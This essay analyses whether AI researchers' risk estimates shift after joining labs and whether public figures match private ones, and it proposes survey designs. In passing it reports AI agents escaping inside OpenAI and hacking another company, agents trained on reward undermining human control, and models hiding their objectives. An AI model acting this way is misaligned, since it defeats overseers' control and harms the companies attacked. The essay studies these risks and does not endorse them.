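*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports at length on the Toronto lectures in which Christiano gave the coin-flip estimate. That 50 percent assumes maximum speed, and Christiano hopes governments will slow things down, so it does not necessarily mean he raised his estimate from 15 percent. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the "maybe 20 percent" but attaches the coin flip to "the next year or so", when Christiano had been talking about three years.

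The best comparison is between the one-year figures from September and November 16. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked Christiano about AIs taking over or disempowering humanity, which is close to the loss of control he had put at 4 percent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, treated his answer as simply 10 percent. Taken literally, his answer that the risk was more like 10 percent than 1 may not be a change, because his old 4 percent was already closer to 10 than to 1 if you compare ratios. The midpoint by ratios is about 3.2 percent (√(1 × 10)), while the midpoint by subtraction is 5.5 percent.

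His estimate probably did rise, though. If he still put the chance of losing control at 4 percent, most of the "maybe 20 percent" would have to come from disruption that leaves humans in charge, which is possible but seems like a lot.

The reasons he gives are about evidence. In September, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* cited the recent pace of progress and the continued difficulty of alignment. It also said that training AI agents to maximize reward could lead them to undermine human control, and that recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility. By November, Constantin reports, he was also citing hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him calling the field's trajectory "extremely alarming over the last three to six months". He wasn't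 known as an alarmist, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, describes him as a longstanding believer in gradual, safe progress.

The whole rise could reflect faster progress, with no change in his view of alignment. He told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the risk comes from superintelligence and that its arrival leads to a takeover 30 percent of the time. A 13 percent chance of superintelligence within a year then gives a 4 percent risk, and a 33 percent chance gives 10 percent. His 2023 estimate of 22 percent for takeover had no date attached, so the 2026 figures may describe much the same danger arriving sooner.

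Cognitive dissonance theory would predict that his risk estimate fell after he joined OpenAI's board, but it rose or stayed flat. This is a weak test of the theory, because he joined to oversee safety, doesn't build the models, and says he owns no OpenAI equity.

It is also possible that the role lowered his figures and worsening news raised them by more. One commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* suggested that being a director may have softened his tone while the immediacy of the risk made it harsher. A critic in the same discussion, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that affiliation with the company had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways". That is a serious charge, but it concerns how people behave and not what probability they privately assign.

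### Whether other people moved in 2026

Researchers had plenty of new evidence to consider, including sharp improvements in AI since late 2025. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, date the first escapes by AI agents inside OpenAI to May and the first attacks on other companies to July. They are campaigning against superintelligence and chose examples that support their case, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked another company.

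Hinton's public estimate hasn't risen from the 10 to 20 percent he gave in 2024. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate for extinction. Nanda and Hubinger gave minimum estimates that month, and neither has an earlier figure for the same question. The safety leaders' median of 25 percent dates from February, before the agent incidents, and nobody has repeated the survey.

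Other estimates barely moved during earlier periods of fast progress. The AI Impacts median was the same in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, as in 2016. Good and bad news may have canceled out, or the typical researcher may have been giving a stock answer that didn't depend much on the state of AI.

Some assessments moved without a change of employer. Leike grew more optimistic during 2025, and Anthropic raised its risk rating after the Claude break-ins. Both changes followed new evidence, though neither came with a percentage.

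An estimate can also stay nearly still for good reasons. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent. She thinks an incident like the July hack had a 90 percent chance of happening if catastrophe is coming and a 70 percent chance if it isn't. After the hack, her estimate should be:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 36%

She had largely expected the hack, so it changes her estimate by only six points, and "over 10 percent" describes that estimate equally well before and after.

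Estimates sometimes change substantially. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, a forum writer explained why their estimate had risen from 3.38 to 17.42 percent in just over a year. Such precision is hard to justify, but the fivefold increase is too large to attribute to rounding.

A burst of alarming statements may show only that people have become more willing to speak. In September 2026, *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly AI newsletter, argued that people were finally admitting a fear they already held. If so, public statements would have changed a great deal while private estimates stayed the same.

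### How much a few cases can show

Kokotajlo's history refutes the claim that everyone who joins a lab lowers their estimate, but it can't rule out an average drop of five or ten points. If job changes had no effect and each new employee's estimate were equally likely to rise or fall, five out of five would fall about 3 percent of the time (1/32). Being reasonably confident of a pattern would therefore require at least five clear cases, all in the same direction, but only Kokotajlo has even roughly comparable figures from before and after joining.

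The estimates are also noisy. Christiano and Carlsmith have both described swings in their own figures large enough to hide an employer effect of six points.

The people in the table are also unusual. A colleague who never gives a number is probably easier to sway than someone who publishes estimates for years, negotiates the freedom to keep writing, or leaves and becomes a whistleblower. Nearly everyone in the table was worried about AI before working at a lab. A forum commenter compared this to theologians mostly believing in God, and said a researcher who switched from capabilities to alignment would be better evidence that technical knowledge leads to worry.

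### A study that could settle it

A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, could separate the explanations. It should start when people apply for safety jobs at the labs, before they have an offer to justify. It should also include capability staff and researchers who work elsewhere, and keep following anyone who changes jobs or leaves the field. Otherwise, if the most worried people left, it would look as though those who remained had become less worried.

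The most important comparison is between applicants who narrowly got a job at a lab and those who narrowly missed one. Suppose both groups' estimates average 30 percent at first. A year later, after some alarming incidents, the new employees average 31 percent and the others 37. The new employees' estimates have risen, but working at a lab appears to have kept them six points lower than they would otherwise have been. Individual histories like Christiano's can't reveal this effect, because nobody knows what he would have said in November without the board seat.

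The study would also need to test whether lab staff and outsiders react differently to the same evidence. Participants could give an estimate, read some test results, and then give another estimate. If working at a lab distorts judgment, lab staff should raise their estimates less than outsiders after bad results and lower them more after good ones. Lab staff may have already seen some results, so the study should use ones that are new to everyone.

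Each question should name an event and a calendar date, such as AI takeover by the end of 2036, and participants should give their independent impression separately from their all-things-considered estimate. With a fixed date, estimates can fall just because less time is left. Someone who expects a steady 4 percent risk each year would say 33.5 percent with ten years left (1 − 0.96¹⁰) and 30.7 percent with nine. Asking about "the next ten years" as well would reveal this, because her answer to that question would stay the same. Asking about the risk if superintelligence arrives would show whether people had changed their minds about alignment or only about timing.

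Estimates from people who leave need more careful interpretation, since a researcher who resigns over safety has already decided that the danger is serious. Layoffs and team closures would be more informative, because the researcher's own estimate usually doesn't cause them. If researchers' estimates also rose after those departures, and rose more than those of colleagues who stayed, working at the lab had probably kept their estimates low.

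Such a study could be fairly small. If estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 from one year to the next, it would need roughly 93 people in each group to detect a difference of 6.5 points, about the size of the tuition-essay effect. A one-off survey would need about 230 in each group. Recruiting 93 newly hired safety researchers could still take several years and would probably require all three labs to cooperate.

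## Whether public figures match private ones

The estimates people gave before and after changing jobs were nearly all public. If researchers tell reporters one number and believe another, a researcher's public estimate could stay at 10 percent for years while their private one doubled. Public estimates might then cluster in the tens of percent only because those are the numbers people at the labs feel able to give.

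Researchers could be understating or overstating their estimates in public. A researcher who doesn't want to embarrass her employer has a reason to sound calm, while a company that presents itself as the careful builder of a dangerous technology may gain when its staff sound alarmed.

### The exchange in September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and explained why on X. He said AI developers sincerely fear their technology may wipe out humanity within a few years. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his post and replies from two safety leads who still work at Anthropic.

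Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate as over 10 percent. He later clarified that he considers today's models low risk and worries about future systems that repeatedly improve themselves, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He added that in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

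Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and employees' stock starts to vest after six, so he told Axios' *Scoop* that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which could gain value if a rival's reputation suffers or lose value if governments restrict the whole industry. Giving up the Anthropic stock is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show how accurately he reported his colleagues' views. He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, which he probably would have left out if he wanted to damage the company as much as possible.

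His post passed 150 million views. Jan Leike's post making a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that part of the difference may come from a cascade, in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it, and points out that this can happen with both true and false claims. The size of the reaction is therefore no evidence about what lab staff privately think. The three endorsements are some evidence, but they came from safety researchers at one company who had all read the same post.

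### What the softening might consist of

Coxon's complaint was about phrasing, and people can soften their phrasing without giving a false number. An executive who privately puts the risk at 20 percent could tell a reporter that it is real and deserves careful research. Fear doesn't imply a particular percentage either, since someone who puts the risk of extinction at 15 percent has good reason to be frightened. So Coxon could be right about the press interviews even if everyone who published a percentage gave their real estimate.

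If people do change the numbers they give in public, those with the highest estimates probably change them most. A researcher whose estimate is 80 percent may say "over 10" to avoid sounding eccentric, which is not a concern for someone at 15 percent. Public estimates would then be closer together than private ones. The surveys of safety researchers, with answers from 2 to 96 percent, are consistent with this, but also with the possibility that researchers with outlying estimates never spoke to the press.

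Hinton is the best-documented case of a public figure that differs from a private one, but he had no employer to protect when he gave it. His public figure is lower than the estimate he reaches on his own because he gives weight to other people's views.

### What Marks's claim would do to the dissonance account

Senior staff have the most invested in the company, so if everyone started with the same beliefs, cognitive dissonance and financial interest should both make them the least worried. Marks says they are the most worried. If he is right, either these pressures are weak or something else outweighs them, such as seeing more of the unreleased models.

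But his claim doesn't show that the pressures are absent. Suppose a senior researcher would put the risk at 60 percent if she worked elsewhere, but says 40 because of her job, while a junior colleague would say 20 but says 18. The senior researcher's estimate is still more than twice as high, although her job has distorted it far more.

The pattern could also come from who gets promoted. Suppose safety staff average 30 percent and everyone else averages 10, regardless of rank. If half of the senior employees work on safety, the senior average is 20 percent. If only a tenth of the junior employees do, the junior average is 12. Marks would be right about the company as a whole, but seniority would make no difference within either group. Such a mix is quite plausible at a company whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety.

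His statement is also personal testimony that gives no figures and doesn't define "senior" or "concerned". He wrote about "AI developers" in general while working at one of them. A colleague who thinks the subject is silly has little reason to discuss it with the head of a safety team. TechSpot attributes the same observation about senior staff to Coxon, so journalists may have counted one observation twice.

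Other insiders disagree, at least about top executives. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) reports that in November 2026 at least 24 sources told Axios that researchers can't control the most advanced models, and that some added that executives are out of touch with the size of the risk. It calls the sources employees, while Parekh's *AI* (2026) describes them as people familiar with the internal debates, which is a wider group. The two groups of insiders could both be right if the most worried people are senior researchers who don't run the company.

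### The letter and the videos

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, covers far more people. It had 1,134 signatures when it came out on July 28, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, and roughly 1,400 by September.

At least seven of the eleven people in the earlier table of estimates signed it, including Benjamin Mann, who put the risk at 10 percent or less, and Hubinger, who put it above 10 percent. Jack Clark, Sam Bowman and Boaz Barak, who appear in neither of the main collections of estimates, also signed it.

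The letter's request was mild. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said they don't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Marks, who signed, wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down". The two accounts may differ only because people can want a slowdown that binds every company and still oppose a pause by their own. But both men were summarizing private conversations about the same letter, and their summaries would give readers very different impressions.

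On the first day, 267 of the signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had both signed openly, so employees at either company probably had little reason to fear punishment for agreeing with them. Some signatories may have worried about future employers or online abuse, or valued their privacy. Some Anthropic employees might have felt pressure to sign because their chief executive had.

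Seventy people added comments to the petition, and several were blunter than executives are in interviews. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that most industry leaders assign an "uncomfortably high probability" to things going terribly wrong. Others were calmer, including Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, who didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta, who thought good outcomes were the most likely. Employees can evidently express quite different levels of worry under their own names, though those who chose to comment aren't typical of their companies.

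Palisade Research, the safety nonprofit that recorded Neel Nanda's estimate, also selected its speakers. Its project, frominside.ai, publishes video testimony from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to The Jerusalem Post, the speakers said their fears were sincere and not marketing, and that the labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Geoffrey Irving, one of the participants, said he and the rest of the field have a duty "to be direct", which suggests he thinks they haven't always been direct.

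Palisade campaigns about these dangers, so it is unlikely to feature a researcher on its website who puts the risk at 1 percent. The videos show that some respected researchers hold alarming views and will say so on camera, but not what share of their colleagues agree.

### Pressure to sound calmer

Researchers at large companies often need permission to talk to journalists. Someone whose remarks lead to a damaging headline may not get permission again, and senior managers may start to see the safety team as troublemakers. Researchers can partly avoid this by using technical language, because "self-exfiltration" alarms fewer readers than "a model escaping from its data center". These pressures can make researchers more guarded in public even if nobody tells them to lie. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, which implies that he hadn't felt free before.

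Departing OpenAI employees used to risk losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. The agreement also barred anyone who signed from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose his equity. OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024, after journalists reported them. Longterm Wiki cites the episode as an example of how restrictive agreements can suppress dissent.

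The terms probably had little direct effect on the published percentages. Leike, Aaronson and Kokotajlo all gave the OpenAI estimates in the table while they still worked there, before any exit agreement could bind them. Giving a percentage for AI in general also isn't criticism of a particular company. The agreement was more likely to keep a former employee from giving the reasons for an estimate, especially if one was that OpenAI cut corners.

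Pressure also comes from investors. Coxon and Hubinger posted a few weeks before Anthropic expected to start marketing its shares. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council, responded that the offering must wait until somebody had investigated the whistleblower's claims. An employee hoping to sell stock that autumn could see that a frank answer might cost her and her colleagues money. Hubinger gave a frank answer anyway and was still leading his team afterward.

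### The charge that high figures are marketing

Critics say the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, raise their valuations and attract regulation that favors established firms. Many people saw Hubinger's post as "fear marketing", according to Axios, while others called it a terrible communications blunder.

The evidence suggests that lab staff believe what they say publicly. Shane Legg put the risk of extinction at 5 to 50 percent in 2011, when DeepMind had no product to promote, and Kokotajlo's estimate was about the same before, during and after his time at OpenAI. Axios told critics that its reporters had talked to dozens of insiders for months and found them increasingly frightened, although it conceded that outsiders can't check warnings this vague. Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, which is unlikely to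 help promote a company known for safety.

Even some hostile critics accept that the staff are sincere. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport guesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are pursuing the riskiest kinds of AI agent because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. He doesn't see money as the main motive, because he thinks they could stop building those agents and lose almost no expected revenue. He still thinks the staff's estimates are wrong, and he doubts that such agents can become superintelligent on their own.

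A subtler version of the marketing charge is that a company can hire people who already hold alarming beliefs and let them speak. This is harder to answer because evidence that the researchers are sincere can't rule it out. Suppose a lab has 20 researchers who put the risk at 30 percent and 20 who put it at 2 percent. If warnings help its image, it might let 10 of the first group give interviews and only 2 of the second. The public average would then be about 25 percent, compared with 16 percent for the whole team, even though everyone had told the truth.

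The public response to Coxon was bad publicity by most standards. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Marketing can backfire, so someone may still have hoped to benefit. But a company choosing its speakers purely for commercial advantage would have had good reason to stop using these speakers.

### What Anthropic told investors

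The State of AI argued in September that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with little downside, because the subject set it apart from its rivals. A share offering would change that, since the company's officers and directors would have to sign a document describing the risks and file it with the US securities regulator.

In its S-1 filing, published on October 26, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that this concern exists "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, which could make their alignment harder to measure. The risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

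The warning is consistent with what Anthropic's staff say elsewhere, so investors and the public were told roughly the same thing. But outsiders can infer very little from it about the probability. Companies list serious risks partly because shareholders can sue over dangers that a filing left out but rarely sue because it listed too many. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have included extinction whether its executives privately put the chance at 1 percent or 40 percent.

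The share price doesn't reveal what investors believed either. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they closed the first day of trading 17 percent higher, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). An investor who expected extinction with a probability of 20 percent could still have bought them. If everyone dies, savings are worth no more than shares in Anthropic, so she would compare investments only by how they perform if people survive.

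On November 18, the day before trading began, a group of critics published the MisAnthropic Statement. They accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its safety branding to court investors, staff and the public. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a coalition that rarely agrees on anything about AI. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19.

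The signatories share a complaint about conduct but disagree about how dangerous AI is, so their statement isn't evidence that Anthropic's staff overstate or understate the risk. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the group that organized the statement, the Center for AI Safety, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". That is an accusation of self-deception, and people who have deceived themselves would give the same figure in private as in public.

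### What an anonymous survey would have to ask

Comparing public and private estimates requires surveying the same people about both. The survey should go to every employee of the three labs, including those who build products or train models, because the letter, the videos and the press interviews all relied on people who had chosen to speak.

| Question | What the answers would show |
|---|---|
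| How likely is it that AI kills all humans by the end of 2036? How likely is an AI takeover by then? | Private estimates of two fixed events |
| What figures would you give a journalist who was going to print your name? | How much people shade their estimates, and in which direction |
| What figures would you give in a meeting with your managers? | Whether the shading starts inside the company |
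| What do you think the median answer is among senior staff here? | Whether people like Marks and Coxon judge their colleagues correctly |
| What are your team, your level and the rough value of your stock? | Whether senior staff are more worried than junior staff in similar jobs |

An outside organization should run any survey of researchers' private estimates and publish no results for groups small enough to identify anyone. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has already surveyed employees of frontier developers about what stops them from speaking up, according to Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, so insiders will answer outsiders' questions at least sometimes.

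A coin flip can protect the answers of some employees who still wouldn't trust a promise of anonymity. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether they put the risk of extinction by the end of 2036 above 10 percent. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the person holds that view. If 70 percent say "yes", the coin accounts for about 50 points, and the estimated share who put the risk above 10 percent is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 40 percent. The method is less precise than a direct question, with a margin of error of about 9 points for 400 answers instead of 5. Asking a random half of the staff directly and the other half with the coin would show whether people adjust their answers even in a confidential survey.

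The response rate would matter more than any of this. Suppose 400 of a lab's 1,000 employees reply, and 240 of them put the risk above 10 percent. That is 60 percent of replies, but the share among all staff could be anywhere from 24 percent, if none of the other 600 put the risk that high, to 84 percent, if all of them do. With 900 replies and the same 60 percent, the range would narrow to 54 to 64 percent. To get that many replies, the labs would probably have to give people time to answer at work and promise in advance to let the organizers publish whatever they found.
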